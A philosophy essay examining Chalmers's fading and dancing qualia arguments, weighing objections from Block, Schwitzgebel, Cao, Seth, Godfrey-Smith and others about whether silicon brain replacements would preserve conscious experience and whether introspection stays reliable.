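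A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that each of a brain's 10^11 neurons gets ten chances to fire every second, which makes 10^12 events, and that at each event a chip's probability of firing differs from the neuron's by at most ε. The probability that the chips make any difference to the pattern of firing within a second is then at most

10^12 × ε.

To guarantee that this stays below 1 percent, we would need ε to be no more than 10^-14. That is far more accuracy than anyone could expect from a device connected to living tissue. (The ten chances per second are only illustrative, but a more realistic figure wouldn't help much.)

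I don't think Chalmers needs this much accuracy. Suppose Joe's chips make him reach for his drink a few milliseconds late, and after a while he cheers at different moments from the spectator. He still says the uniforms are bright red, and he still seems to believe it. If he is really experiencing a faded pink, he is as wrong about his experience as before. Chalmers can therefore weaken F3 to require only that every system in the series is similar enough to the spectator to make the same judgements about its experience. His conclusion becomes weaker too. It now covers any system close enough to a conscious brain, and it allows slight differences in experience.

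Godfrey-Smith could still resist the weaker premise if the accumulated differences were large. If even the best possible chips left Joe slow and confused, F8 would be false, because something would be impairing his judgement. His experience might then fade along with his abilities, as it does when someone falls asleep. That wouldn't be puzzling or support Chalmers's conclusion. So the objection needs evidence that replacement would damage Joe's mind, not just change his timing.

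### If silicon can't do the job

Chalmers has two replies to people who doubt that silicon parts could ever be good enough. The first is that technical obstacles don't matter. He sees no reason to think the laws of nature forbid a prosthetic neuron, and he mentions that people already have prosthetic arms and legs. This comparison doesn't help him much, because a prosthetic arm doesn't have to exchange chemicals with the surrounding tissue at thousands of points. The second reply, mentioned earlier, is that if silicon can't duplicate a brain's organisation, silicon systems are irrelevant to the invariance principle.

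Mogensen agrees that the principle is only a conditional about what isomorphs would experience. He notes that someone can accept it and also believe that the only possible isomorphs consist of neurons, glia and similar cells. Cao says her arguments are compatible with organisational invariance for the same reason. She questions whether anything very different from a brain could have a brain's organisation, and leaves open whether it would be conscious if it did.

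This reply defends the principle better than it defends the argument. Chalmers claims that if absent qualia are naturally possible, so are fading qualia. This requires half-replaced brains to be naturally possible too. Seth objects that we can't learn much about the actual world by "just imagining" situations that the laws of nature probably rule out. I think he is right. A law of nature that prevented anyone like Joe from existing would also prevent fading qualia, but we couldn't infer from it whether Robot was conscious.

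If the laws rule out every silicon isomorph, Robot could not exist and the principle doesn't apply to silicon. But the laws might allow a complete silicon brain and rule out partly replaced ones, a possibility Mogensen mentions and sets aside. The principle would then apply to Robot, but the fading argument would not support it, because no series of intermediate systems would connect Robot to the spectator.

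Chalmers replies that gradual replacement must be possible between some systems, and that it would be arbitrary if the invariance principle held for those systems and no others. That depends on which systems they are. If surgeons could replace neurons with other kinds of living cell but never with chips, someone who thinks consciousness depends on biology would expect the principle to hold only between living systems. To challenge this view, Chalmers would need a series of gradual replacements that connects living systems to non-living ones.

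So F3 might be false, but it doesn't beg the question, because people can investigate what chips and neurons do without first deciding which of them can support experience.

### Choosing a grain

In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?*, the philosopher Ned Block distinguishes a role from its realiser. For example, a vase's fragility is a role, its tendency to break when hit, and the realiser is whatever in its structure makes it break. Block argues that people who think the right computations are enough for consciousness have moved too fast, because the biological mechanisms that carry out those computations might matter too. He also discussed the paper's title question on the podcast Mindscape in January 2026.

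Whether something counts as a role or a realiser depends on how finely the system is described. A spike helps realise a computation, but it is also a role that ion channels in the cell membrane realise. Cao quotes William Lycan's remark that "neuron" can be as much a functional description as "pain". A defender of functional organisation can therefore always describe the system more finely and include in its organisation what previously counted only as a realiser.

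This leads to a dilemma about how finely to describe the spectator's organisation. If the description is coarse, many things could share that organisation, but only because the description leaves out most of what his neurons do. Calling the rest mere implementation seems to assume what a biological theorist denies. If the description is very fine, it includes nitric oxide, growth, chemical damage and electrical rhythms. A biological theorist can then accept the invariance principle, since only something very like a brain could have the same organisation. Cao accepts that very fine-grained functionalism pushes us towards a "biologically chauvinistic" theory of the mind.

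William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale, whom Cao discusses, give a reason to take the finer grain seriously. People who say that humans and octopuses feel the same kind of pain are describing pain coarsely. The two animals' brains are also alike when described that coarsely. In a more detailed description the brains differ, but the pains probably do too. Under the invariance principle, matching systems have qualitatively identical experiences, not just pain of some sort, so we might expect the match to have to be very detailed.

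Chalmers's rule is that the grain must be fine enough to fix behavioural dispositions. The effects of nitric oxide therefore belong to a person's organisation if and only if they could ever change what the person would do.

As it stands, this rule allows too many descriptions. Describing the change detector as a single part with four states fixes its behaviour just as well as describing it as two parts. In principle, we could also describe the spectator as a single part with an astronomical number of states. A machine that looked up every response in a table, and had no parts corresponding to his neurons, would share that organisation. Chalmers generally works at the level of neurons, which excludes the table, but his rule doesn't require him to. He needs a further reason to divide the system one way rather than another.

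A biological theorist will also ask why a level of detail that fixes behaviour should fix experience. Chalmers allows that experience might depend on something finer, but rejects this because it would lead to subjects like Joe, who have false beliefs about their own experience. So his claim that any finer detail is mere implementation is a conclusion of the argument rather than a question-begging assumption, and it depends on F7 and F10.

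Chalmers needs the person's false beliefs about his own experience to get from behaviour to experience, and many critics miss this. Seth reports Block's complaint that the replacement scenario begs the question, because if consciousness depends on its material, then replacing the neurons would affect it. Godfrey-Smith more or less agrees, and says that unchanged behaviour doesn't show that experience is unchanged. They would be right about a simpler argument, on which experience must stay the same because behaviour does. Seth's own summary is close to that argument. It contrasts the person's vanishing experience with his normal behaviour and leaves out his false beliefs. A critic who thinks Chalmers begs the question has to find the fault in what he says about those beliefs.

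### What the biological details are for

Chalmers can use the dilemma about grain against his critics. If a biological detail that someone thinks is important for experience affects what the brain does, an isomorph has to reproduce that effect. If the detail affects experience but not what the brain does, changing it would produce someone like Joe.

Block has suggested, for instance, that experience might depend on the way signals in the brain keep changing from electrical to chemical form and back. Godfrey-Smith explains this alternation by arguing that a purely chemical brain would be slow, and a purely electrical one might not easily rewire itself through learning. If he is right, the alternation provides both speed and flexibility, which a chip might achieve by other means. Block would then have to say that the alternation matters to experience apart from these benefits, and that someone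 who lost it would lose experience while continuing to think, learn and talk about his experiences as before.

Seth has a more developed theory. He defends biological naturalism, which he defines as the view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. His reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. What we perceive is the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals.
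2. Some of these guesses are about the body. Their main purpose is to keep it in a condition in which it can survive, and they may be the basis of emotion and mood.
3. Individual cells, including neurons, also have to keep themselves alive, and they do so by continually rebuilding their own parts.
4. The same process of reducing error and disorder runs all the way from the cell's chemistry to conscious perception.
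5. So we probably can't separate the process that supports experience from the living material in which it happens.

Seth adds that life might not have to be based on carbon, so his view doesn't exclude every artificial system. Step 4 relies on the free energy principle, a mathematical account of how living things resist disorder, and he admits that the principle's larger claims remain controversial.

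This gives a biological theorist a reason to care about metabolism other than prejudice against machines, but she still has to answer Chalmers's argument. A chip does not rebuild itself, but it might send its neighbours the same signals that a self-rebuilding cell would. If Joe's experience fades anyway, he doesn't realise it, and Seth has to explain why that is acceptable. Thagard (2022) also appeals to metabolism in *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism*, arguing that unavoidable trade-offs between energy and information undermine substrate independence. Here too, it matters whether the energy requirements are supposed to prevent engineers from building an isomorph or to leave a working isomorph without experience.

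Cao and Godfrey-Smith can avoid the difficulty by saying that biological details matter because of what they do, and that silicon can't do the same things. This is consistent with functionalism. Godfrey-Smith says that one can reject the usual claims about multiple realisability from within functionalism, and Cao describes her reasons as functionalist. They disagree with Chalmers about which machines are possible, but they could still agree with him about what a perfect isomorph would experience, if there could be one.

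### A silicon brain and a program

So far, the replacement parts have been separate physical devices. Each chip sits in a neuron's place, or controls transmitters there, and acts on the cells or chips around it. A computer simulating the same brain would instead store a number for each neuron's state. A processor would go through the numbers, looking up each neuron's neighbours to calculate what that neuron does next.

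According to integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, this could be decisive. Seth notes that the theory ties consciousness to cause-effect structure and not to functional organisation. To apply it, one takes a system's physical units, such as neurons or transistors, and works out how much their present state reveals about what they were doing just before and what they will do next. One then finds the division of the system into parts that loses the least of this information. The amount lost is called Φ (phi), and a system whose Φ is zero has no experience as a whole. The change detector's Φ is zero because its part A affects B but B never affects A, so blocking all influence from B to A loses no information.

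Supporters of the theory conclude that a computer could simulate a human brain perfectly and still have almost no experience, because its transistors don't affect one another the way neurons do. A chip-for-neuron brain might have rich experience if each chip acts as a single unit and keeps the neuron's connections. A supporter of the theory can therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion about Robot but reject it for a program that simulates a brain.

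Chalmers's definition of functional organisation doesn't clearly distinguish the two machines. It requires the parts' states to depend on one another in the right pattern, and the simulation's stored numbers do so through the processor. A commenter on an online version of Mogensen's paper doubts that this is enough, because neurons respond to local activity on their own, whereas nothing in the simulation would change without the central program that manages the updates. If that program counts as an extra part, the simulation doesn't have the brain's organisation, and the invariance principle doesn't apply to it.

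Chalmers takes the more generous view. In his series of homunculi, the stage with one homunculus for each neuron resembles a silicon brain. The homunculi then take over each other's tasks until only one is left with its paper records. This last stage resembles a program, with the homunculus as processor. Chalmers calls the homunculus "a sort of causal facilitator", meaning that it belongs to the links between the parts and isn't a part itself.

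At one neuron per second, the homunculus would need more than 3,000 years to update 10^11 neurons once. Chalmers would have to either speed it up enormously or slow down the basketball game, and slowing the game would rely on his claim that a change of speed wouldn't alter experience.

If we allow him that, a supporter of integrated information theory is in much the same position as a biological theorist. She thinks experience fades or stops as the homunculi double up, while the system keeps talking about the bright uniforms. But Chalmers's defence of F7 is weaker here than it was for the half-silicon Joe. His "no room" reply to Searle relied on the patient's remaining neurons working as before, but no neurons remain by the time the homunculi start to double up. So he has to rely entirely on the view that organisation fixes belief, and his opponent may say that the system's beliefs fade along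 with its experience.

He can make a better case by connecting a program directly to a living brain, as in Pelczar's example of Blocky, who has a computer running spreadsheets in place of a visual cortex. Integrated information theory implies that replacing the computer with living cortex would transform Blocky's visual experience. But the rest of his brain is made of ordinary neurons that receive the same signals before and after the exchange, so it is hard to see how he could come to believe that anything had changed.

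The dancing argument therefore applies about as well to a program that replaces one brain region as it does to a chip. To extend it to a program that simulates a whole brain, Chalmers has to replace the other regions in the same way and then combine the separate programs into one. By the last replacement, hardly any neurons are left. All the evidence that people notice large changes in their experience comes from subjects with living brains, and someone who doubts that programs are conscious has little reason to apply it to a subject who is almost entirely a program.

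## Whether a rational subject can be wrong about its own experience

Chalmers lacks evidence from non-living brains, which may be a problem for his claims about Joe as well as those about programs. If Joe's experience has faded, his introspection (his ability to tell what he is experiencing) has failed badly, because he sees a dull pink and judges that he is seeing bright red. Chalmers dismisses this case using F10, the premise that no rational, unimpaired, conscious subject could be wrong about nearly everything he experiences. Without F10, the fading argument shows nothing about Robot. Mogensen wants to resist the argument but considers it the strongest one for substrate independence.

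### What Chalmers claims about introspection

F10 leaves room for errors in introspection. Chalmers claims that a conscious being with the right concepts is at least capable of forming reasonable judgements about its experiences, and he calls this one of the most salient empirical facts about experience. He makes exceptions for distraction, irrationality and "functional pathology", so a person who doesn't notice her headache while running for a train and a person with a high fever aren't counterexamples.

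Chalmers can't make F10 true by definition, since he grants that fading qualia are logically possible. Block reports that Adam Pautz argued in an online discussion that if some possible worlds contain fading qualia, it is a contingent fact that ours doesn't, and it would be strange to learn such a fact by reflection alone. So F10 needs evidence, which Chalmers takes from familiar cases.

### Joe's pathology

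In *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), Block grants most of what Chalmers needs. He agrees that experience wouldn't vanish when a single neuron is replaced, because the brain does everything through the joint activity of many neurons, and he knows of no accepted model of a brain process in which destroying one neuron has massive effects. He also sets aside his doubts about whether chips could do a neuron's work, and accepts that Joe is badly wrong about his own experience. This is counterintuitive, but Block says that pointing that out is not an argument.

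Chalmers adds that Joe suffers from no functional pathology, which seems to leave his mistake without a cause. Block replies that "functional pathology" is ambiguous. An experience of pink normally enables a person to judge that she is seeing something pink, but Joe has one and insists that he is seeing bright red. Block asks why this failure of introspection isn't a pathology. Chalmers must mean that Joe's parts affect one another exactly as a healthy person's do, whatever his states feel like. The only reason Block can find to prefer this meaning is functionalism, which the argument is supposed to support.

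The meaning we choose for "unimpaired" affects two premises, because Chalmers says in F8 that Joe is unimpaired and in F10 that an unimpaired subject can't be so wrong about its own experience.

| What "no functional pathology" means | F8: Joe has none | F10: a subject with none can't be badly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Introspection works normally | False, if his experience has faded | True by definition |
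| The parts affect one another as a healthy person's do | True by the set-up | Needs evidence |

As with "rational", Chalmers has to use the weaker, organisational meaning in both premises. Choosing it doesn't beg the question, because his reason for F10 is that conscious beings have been able to judge their experiences in every familiar case. His argument would be circular if he instead defended F10 by claiming that a healthy organisation guarantees the matching experience. Block's charge therefore doesn't apply to the definition, though it may still apply to the step from familiar cases to Joe.

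Block considers another way for Chalmers to avoid the ambiguity. Chalmers could list the conditions that make introspection unreliable, such as distraction and self-deception, and observe that Joe has none of them. Block objects that leaving Joe's own condition off the list begs the question.

This seems too quick. Psychologists could compile the list before anyone mentioned silicon, by studying which conditions accompany introspective mistakes in living people. They could recognise each condition by signs such as drunkenness, sleepiness or self-contradiction, without first knowing that the person was wrong about her experience. Joe shows no such signs, so the psychologists would conclude that he had none of the listed conditions, whatever they thought of functionalism. The list might be incomplete, since nobody has examined a person with a silicon visual cortex. F10 would then lack support,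 but that is a different fault from begging the question.

Block objects more convincingly that drawing up the list from familiar cases teaches us nothing about why introspection works when it does. He thinks we should look for the mechanisms by which experiences produce judgements, and he takes his own account of them from vision science.

### Experience without access

Block distinguishes having an experience from having access to it. People have access to an experience when they can use its content in reasoning, planning, memory and speech. He thinks the two depend on different machinery, so that one can occur without the other.

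Some of Block's evidence comes from tests of brief vision, such as George Sperling's experiment. People saw an array of twelve letters for an instant and said they had seen them all, but they could name only about four. If a tone just after the array disappeared indicated which row to report, they could name most of that row, whichever it was. Block concludes that they had experienced more letters than they could bring into thought. Peter Carruthers objects that the contrast may be between rich perception and limited working memory, both conscious in every sense.

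Victor Lamme's recurrent processing theory would explain how this could happen. Signals from the eyes reach the first visual area of the cortex and travel on to areas that specialise in things such as motion or faces, which then send signals back to the earlier areas. On Lamme's theory, this feedback makes a perception conscious. The feedback loops lie among the visual areas, so the frontal regions that people use for reasoning and report need not take part. The rival global workspace theory implies that a perception becomes conscious only when a network of frontal and parietal neurons broadcasts its content to the rest of the mind, at least 270 milliseconds after the stimulus. This rules out experience without access, which on Lamme's theory happens whenever the feedback occurs without the broadcast.

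Block is sympathetic to Lamme's theory but hasn't committed to it. He leaves open whether the theory's feedback loops are part of what experience is or only help to cause it, as blood flow does.

Block also appeals to infants. Those between six and eleven months old look less and less at a screen that keeps showing the same colour, then look more when the colour changes. Block argues that they see colours without having colour concepts, so they can't use what they see in thought. If this seeing is conscious, they have experience without access. He admits that nobody has direct evidence that it is, but he finds it likely because the infants seem to get bored, and he has never heard of unconscious boredom.

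These examples weaken F10 less than they seem to. A baby with no beliefs about her experience can't have false beliefs about it, and Chalmers limits his claim to beings with the right concepts. Sperling's subjects said that they saw all the letters, and if Block is right, they did see them all. In these cases people experience more than they can make judgments about, whereas Joe confidently judges that he has an experience he lacks.

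Lamme's theory doesn't imply that Joe's experience fades either. If surgeons replace his visual cortex neuron by neuron, the chips send signals back to earlier areas just as the neurons did, so the loops remain. To conclude that his experience fades, Block also has to assume that the loops produce experience only in living tissue, and the experiments on letters and babies don't support that assumption.

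They do support him on a more general point. If experience arises in the visual areas and judgement elsewhere, the two agree only because the right signals pass between them. Vision science therefore lets someone with no opinion about silicon ask what would happen if a different device sent the same signals. That question makes F10 look less secure. F10 looks safest on the workspace theory, where experience and access can't separate. But that theory is already functional, so Chalmers can't use it to persuade someone who doubts functionalism.

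Block's book also contains an example of healthy adults whose judgements may depart from their experience. In an experiment by Dobromir Rahnev and colleagues (2011), people judged the tilt of striped patterns. The experimenters gave an unattended pattern extra contrast, so that people could judge its tilt as accurately as that of a fainter pattern they were attending to. People still rated the unattended pattern as more visible. Hakwan Lau and Richard Brown take this to show that people experienced the unattended pattern more strongly.

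Block suspects that only the judgement changed. Attention steadies a signal, so the signal from the unattended pattern varied more and crossed the threshold for "visible" more often. He compares this to judging which of two demonstrations is louder by listening for painfully loud noises. The more unruly one would be judged louder, even if both were equally loud on average. If he is right, normal brains make a systematic error about experience through a mechanism researchers can describe. The error is small, though, and depends on inattention, which Chalmers excludes.

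### Patients who deny a deficit

Chalmers's critics can point to a more dramatic example, Anton syndrome, in which people who lose their sight through brain damage insist that they can see. Chalmers calls this "blindness denial" and accepts that such patients believe they are having visual experiences when they probably have none. He replies that they are not fully rational. Someone whose belief-forming mechanisms are damaged might believe anything, including that he is Napoleon, whereas Joe draws sensible inferences and shows no sign of confabulation.

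This description doesn't fit denial of illness very well. Block points out that patients who deny one deficit may complain about others. When a doctor tells people who are paralysed on one side to raise the paralysed arm, some say they are raising it while they can see it lying still. According to Aikaterini Fotopoulou and colleagues, whom Block cites, hallucination probably doesn't explain this. If these patients had lost their reason, we would expect them to be wrong about much more. An error confined to one arm, or to sight, suggests a fault in how the brain keeps track of that limb or sense.

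But Block concedes that the patients' behaviour reveals their mistake. They fall when they try to walk, because they don't know that one leg is paralysed. They also keep their belief when the evidence against it is in front of them. Joe never faces such evidence, because he can do everything that someone with vivid experience can do. The paralysed patients may also be wrong only about the arm, and not about their experience, since in the videos Block has seen, nobody asked them whether they had the experience of moving it.

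Anton syndrome does weaken one part of Chalmers's case, his claim that Robot's errors would be less troubling than Joe's because nobody is there to be wrong. A patient with Anton syndrome is conscious, since she can hear her doctor and feel the bed, yet she believes she can see although she is blind. Being conscious didn't protect her from a massive error about her own experience. If other people avoid such errors, it must be because their brains retain something hers has lost, and Chalmers has to show that Joe still has it.

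### How rich experience is

Schwitzgebel argued in 2010 that we can find radical error without looking at patients. Ask people how much they are experiencing at this moment. Some of them say that their experience is full of precise detail, across a wide visual field and in hearing and touch as well. Others say that they experience only one or a few things at a time, and that someone absorbed in what she sees has no experience of the feet in her shoes. Schwitzgebel thinks this is a real disagreement and not a quarrel about words. He also doubts that the two groups have radically different experiences. In that case, if a fraction p of people describe experience as rich and everyone else describes it as sparse, the fraction who are badly wrong is at least

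min(p, 1 − p).

Sperling's experiments on letters bear on the same dispute. If his subjects experienced all twelve letters, people who call experience sparse are underestimating it, and if they experienced only the few they could name, people who call it rich are overestimating it. Either way, many sane and healthy adults are mistaken about something as basic as how much they experience.

Schwitzgebel explains how people could be wrong about their own experience. A child who opens the refrigerator to see whether the light is on always finds it on. Someone who checks whether she feels her shoes may likewise create the feeling by checking, and then assume it was there all along. He concludes that if ordinary people can make this mistake, it isn't absurd for a half-replaced person to make a similar one.

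Joe's mistake is only partly like these. People disagree about experience outside their attention, where the refrigerator effect can mislead them, but Joe is wrong about the colour he experiences while staring at a uniform. Chalmers also describes him as "incapable of getting in touch" with his experience, while someone who is wrong about whether she constantly feels her shoes might come to doubt her view after reading Schwitzgebel.

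Still, Joe's mistaken belief that his whole visual field is full of fine detail is no longer surprising, since many other people believe the same about theirs and may be just as wrong. Chalmers would do better to claim only that a rational, unimpaired subject is not grossly wrong about an experience she is attending to. This narrower claim would not weaken his argument, since Joe would also be wrong about the experiences he attends to.

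### The audience problem

Schwitzgebel (2022), in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*, raises a different problem, which would remain even if human introspection were excellent. He and David Billy Udell first raised it against Susan Schneider's Chip Test. Schneider proposed to test whether a material supports consciousness by swapping it into someone's brain piece by piece and checking whether that person loses any experience.

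The fading argument is meant for someone who wonders whether a silicon brain could be conscious at all. Robot says that he is conscious, but she doesn't take his word for it, or she wouldn't need the argument. Joe's reports come from the same organisation, and partly from the same kind of chips, so Schwitzgebel asks why she should trust Joe when she doesn't trust Robot.

He argues that she faces the difficulty whatever she thinks introspection is. She may think it can't go wrong, because a genuine introspective judgement contains the experience it is about, as when someone thinks "I'm experiencing this". Then Robot doesn't introspect but only produces words that sound like introspection, and she has to wonder whether Joe does the same. Or she may think introspection gathers information about experience and sometimes gets it wrong. Then Robot may introspect and falsely conclude that he is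 conscious, and if he can make that mistake, Joe can surely make a smaller one. The slow pace of the operations doesn't rule out such a mistake, because people often miss gradual changes.

Schwitzgebel made the point more precise in *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument* (2024), a second post with the same title. He picks two neighbouring systems in the series, one so close to Robot that it has no experience if Robot has none, and another that may have a little. The doubter has no reason to trust the first system's reports, and the second differs from it by only a few chips. She could extend her trust in the spectator to systems closer to Robot, or extend her distrust of Robot to systems closer to the spectator. Schwitzgebel sees no basis in the set-up for choosing between these options or deciding where to stop.

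Chalmers can reply that his argument supposes Joe's experience has faded and asks whether a conscious person in that condition would believe it was vivid, so it doesn't rely on Joe's word. Distrusting Robot doesn't settle that question, because a doubter can think Robot may have no experience and still expect a conscious being to know roughly what its experience is like. Similarly, someone who hears a recorded voice say "I'm in pain" can disbelieve it because she thinks nobody is there, and still be sure that people in pain hardly ever mistake it for pleasure. Alex Popescu makes a related point in a comment on the 2022 post. He says the intended audience will accept that the intermediate systems genuinely introspect, since it already accepts that they are conscious.

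This answers the charge that the doubter would be inconsistent if she accepted F10, but it doesn't give her a reason to accept it. If Robot has no experience, he still says that the uniforms look bright, because his chips send the same signals whether or not any experience accompanies them. Joe's chips do the same, and his remaining experience can't correct him, since by F7 his organisation alone settles what he judges. So if experience depends on neurons, we should expect Joe to be mistaken. Schwitzgebel can therefore grant that Joe, unlike Robot, is conscious, and ask why being conscious should make him accurate. Chalmers's only answer is that being conscious has made everyone else accurate.

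### From living people to Joe

Even the evidence about everyone else is indirect, because nobody can inspect another person's experience and compare it with what she says. We can only check her in other ways, for instance by asking her to sort two shades she claims look different. Joe would pass every such check whether or not his experience had faded.

But suppose that introspection does work well in people. At least two generalisations fit this evidence:

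- **Unrestricted:** conscious subjects who are rational, attentive and organisationally healthy are roughly right about their experience.
- **Living only:** such subjects are roughly right if their brains consist of living tissue, and may be badly wrong otherwise.

F10 requires the unrestricted generalisation. Imagine a doubter who starts by giving it a probability of 0.3. She gives another 0.3 to the possibility that introspection works in living subjects only, and 0.4 to the possibility that it is unreliable even in ordinary people. Suppose the evidence from ordinary people then rules out this last possibility. The other two rise to 0.5 each:

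0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3) = 0.5.

The numbers are illustrative. The evidence has made F10 more probable, so by Frank Jackson's standard Chalmers doesn't beg the question. But it has made the rival view more probable by the same factor, so by Walter Sinnott-Armstrong's stricter standard, which requires a reason to exclude the disputed alternatives, Chalmers has given the doubter no reason to accept F10. The doubter also knew from the start that people are usually right about their experience, so she has probably already taken this into account.

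Chalmers could answer that people extend regularities to new cases all the time, as they do with heated metals. A doubter who rejected F10 merely because silicon is new would be unreasonable.

Her more specific reason is that she suspects experience depends on material, while Chalmers has asked her to accept that judgement depends on organisation. If both are true, changing the material while keeping the organisation is how one would change experience without changing judgement. Similarly, someone whose compass has always pointed north shouldn't expect it to do so in a room where she suspects there is a large magnet. The more seriously someone takes a biological theory, the less she can infer about Joe from the evidence from living people. This is awkward for Chalmers, because the people who take such theories seriously are the ones he wants to persuade.

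Block illustrates the point with a theory he doesn't accept. Stuart Hameroff and Roger Penrose propose that consciousness depends on quantum processes in microtubules, tiny structures that help cells keep their shape. If they are right, microtubule activity has helped to cause people's reports of their experiences, and those reports have been accurate. Joe has lost many of his microtubules, and chips now cause him to say the same words. The theory predicts that he will be wrong about his experience, so his error can't refute it. Block uses the same argument to defend his own vaguer view that experience depends on something in our biology, perhaps its electrochemical character.

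Besides protecting the biological theorist from refutation, this defence explains why introspection works in ordinary people. If an experience is a certain kind of neural activity, and that activity causes the person's judgement about it, then it is no accident that the judgement matches the experience. The theorist therefore doesn't need to treat the reliability of introspection as a brute fact that happens to hold only for living things.

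Chalmers could appeal to simplicity, since a theory on which the spectator, Joe and Robot are all conscious and all correct about their experience is simpler than one on which introspection fails somewhere along the series. Schwitzgebel agrees that it is more elegant, but says the intended audience suspects that nature may be inelegant in just this respect. If simplicity could persuade them, Chalmers could use it to support substrate independence directly, without the case of Joe. And if he counted only organisation as a relevant similarity between Joe and ordinary people, on the ground that material makes no difference to whether introspection works, he would beg the question.

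He has a more independent reason for F10, which is that denying it would call into question everyone's knowledge of their own experience. SelfAwarePatterns, commenting on the 2022 post, asks how we know that we aren't already like the fully replaced system, convinced that our consciousness is real. The biological theorist believes that her own experience is vivid. By F7, she would believe this just as firmly if half her brain were silicon and her experience had faded. A brain scan could show her that her brain contains no silicon, but this would reassure her only if she already knew that neurons support vivid experience. Her evidence for that comes from people's judgements about their own experiences, including hers.

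Someone who finds this intolerable has a reason to accept F10 based on confidence in her own experience, not on any opinion about chips. Block replies that a possibility can be absurd without being impossible. If he sends himself a text saying that he has run out of milk, the text is evidence that he once had some. That evidence would be misleading if the world had come into existence a moment ago with the text already in it. Familiar cases offer no precedent for evidence that is misleading on such a scale, but that doesn't show that the world couldn't have begun that way.

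The biological theorist can add that knowledge doesn't usually require ruling out every case that would seem the same. An awake person can know that she is awake, even though she might believe it just as firmly in a dream. Likewise, if her vivid experience causes her belief that it is vivid, she may know what it is like, although Joe would hold the same belief and be wrong. This account of knowledge is harder to accept for a present headache than for the past or the outside world, because people expect to know their own pains without relying on the right connection between the pain and the belief.

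## Whether a change of experience must be noticed

A person with a headache can know what it feels like without comparing it with anything. To notice that the headache has changed, she also has to know what it felt like a moment ago. The dancing argument depends on a subject's ability to make this kind of comparison. In premise D10, Chalmers claims that a rational subject who is paying attention to an apple would have to notice if his experience of it changed from red to blue. If he could miss the change, Chalmers says, only "the most slender of threads" would connect consciousness with cognition.

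### One flip of the switch

Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima (1998) make the most thorough attack on this premise in *Let's Dance!*. They accept much of Chalmers's position, including a functional account of cognition and the principle that consciousness and cognition normally fit together. They even agree that it would be very implausible for colours to dance before someone's eyes without his noticing. But they deny that this happens when someone flips the switch.

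They object that Chalmers confuses a change in experience with an experience of change. If one person is looking at a red wall and another at a blue one, their experiences differ, but neither person experiences the difference. Similarly, a system may have a red experience before the flip and a blue one after it without experiencing red turning into blue.

Van Heuveln and colleagues call the man with the switch Bob. To avoid assuming that he is one person throughout, they use "CarboBob" for the whole system when Bob's own visual cortex is connected, and "SiliBob" for the system when the silicon copy is connected. They then ask whether the newly connected system experiences any change. On their account, one flip goes like this:

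| | Just before the flip | Just after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| Connected system | CarboBob | SiliBob |
| Present experience of the apple | Red | Blue |
| Apple's colour a moment ago, as remembered | Red | Blue |
| Result of comparing the two | No change | No change |

SiliBob remembers a blue apple, even though CarboBob saw red a second earlier. Chalmers holds that experiences accompany physical states and are not physical states themselves, so a brain can't store an experience and retrieve it later. Van Heuveln and colleagues propose that people remember a colour by using some of the same mechanisms they use to see it. After the flip, those mechanisms are silicon, so the remembered apple is blue too.

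This theory of memory is open to doubt, because a brain might keep a record of red without keeping the experience, just as a note can record that a room was warm without being warm. But a record elsewhere in Bob's brain wouldn't help him notice the change. Both cortices send the same signals to the rest of the brain, so a record made while he was seeing red is exactly like one made while he was seeing blue, and Bob has nothing to compare the blue with wherever his memories are stored.

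Van Heuveln and colleagues also imagine a switch that replaces Bob's whole brain. Each flip destroys the old brain and instantly puts a copy made of the other material in its place. SiliBob's physical state is then the same as if there had never been a carbon brain, so they argue that his experience must be the same too. He can't experience an apple turning from red to blue, because a SiliBob who had just come into existence wouldn't. They conclude that the same reasoning applies to the original switch. Bob is now physically as he would be if he had always used the silicon cortex, and in that case he would notice no change.

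Someone who thinks that experience depends on the past could reject this last argument. Most biological theorists couldn't, because they think experience depends on what is happening in the brain at the time.

### Equivocation, begging the question, or both

Van Heuveln and colleagues say that Chalmers equivocates between the two kinds of change, which makes his argument invalid. They also say that he assumes without justification that Bob is a single individual, and so gets the conclusion he wants. They think it is equally reasonable to identify an individual by physical make-up or by functional organisation, so any argument that relies on the notion of an individual will beg the question.

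Chalmers's wording sometimes invites the charge of equivocation. In one version, the colours dance before the system's "inner eye", as if a small spectator in the rest of the brain received red from one cortex and then blue from the other. Van Heuveln and colleagues rightly object that there is no such spectator. But in the 1995 paper, Chalmers explicitly states the principle that when someone's experience changes significantly, she can notice the change. An argument that includes this principle as a premise doesn't equivocate, and any fault would be in the premise.

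The charge of begging the question concerns whether the experiences all belong to one subject. Chalmers agrees that they have to, and says this is why he makes the replaced area small. Replacing a small part of someone's visual cortex seems unlikely to turn him into someone else, and if 10 percent of the brain is too much, Chalmers is willing to use 5 percent or less. He gives a similar answer to William Greenberg, who pointed out in 1998 that a system could go on feeling and reporting that it was the same person even if it wasn't.

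Chalmers's reply seems right. People who lose a small part of their visual cortex in a stroke are still the same people afterwards, and we can accept this without having a view about silicon. A doubter therefore has an independent reason to accept that Bob survives the flip.

But it doesn't follow that Bob would notice the change. A person can have a red experience and then a blue one without retaining the first for comparison. This argument about memory works whether there is one Bob or two, so Chalmers's reply about identity doesn't answer it. Chalmers could still rightly insist that Bob is badly wrong about what he was seeing a second ago. But that error is in Bob's memory, and he may be right about how the apple looks to him now.

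Chalmers could avoid relying on memory if people experienced change directly. Perhaps an experience lasts for a short time, and one that starts red and ends blue is an experience of red turning into blue. This would follow from the view that the timing of what people experience closely matches the timing of the experiences themselves. Watzl argues against that view using silencing illusions. In one, a ring of dots keeps changing colour, but the dots seem to stop changing when the ring starts to rotate. Watzl concludes that the changes people experience are not closely related to changes in the experience itself. If he is right, Chalmers can't infer from Bob's red and blue experiences that Bob experiences a change.

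### The same input from a different experience

Schwitzgebel's model, in which an introspection module depends on signals from the visual cortex, explains why Bob would miss the change without saying anything about memory. Let v be Bob's visual experience and s the signals that reach the module. His judgement depends on the signals, so

judgement = j(s).

The flip changes v from red to blue but leaves s unchanged, so Bob's judgement, j(s), stays the same. A more realistic model wouldn't help Bob notice the change. Even if many parts of his brain contributed to the judgement, each would still receive the same signals as before.

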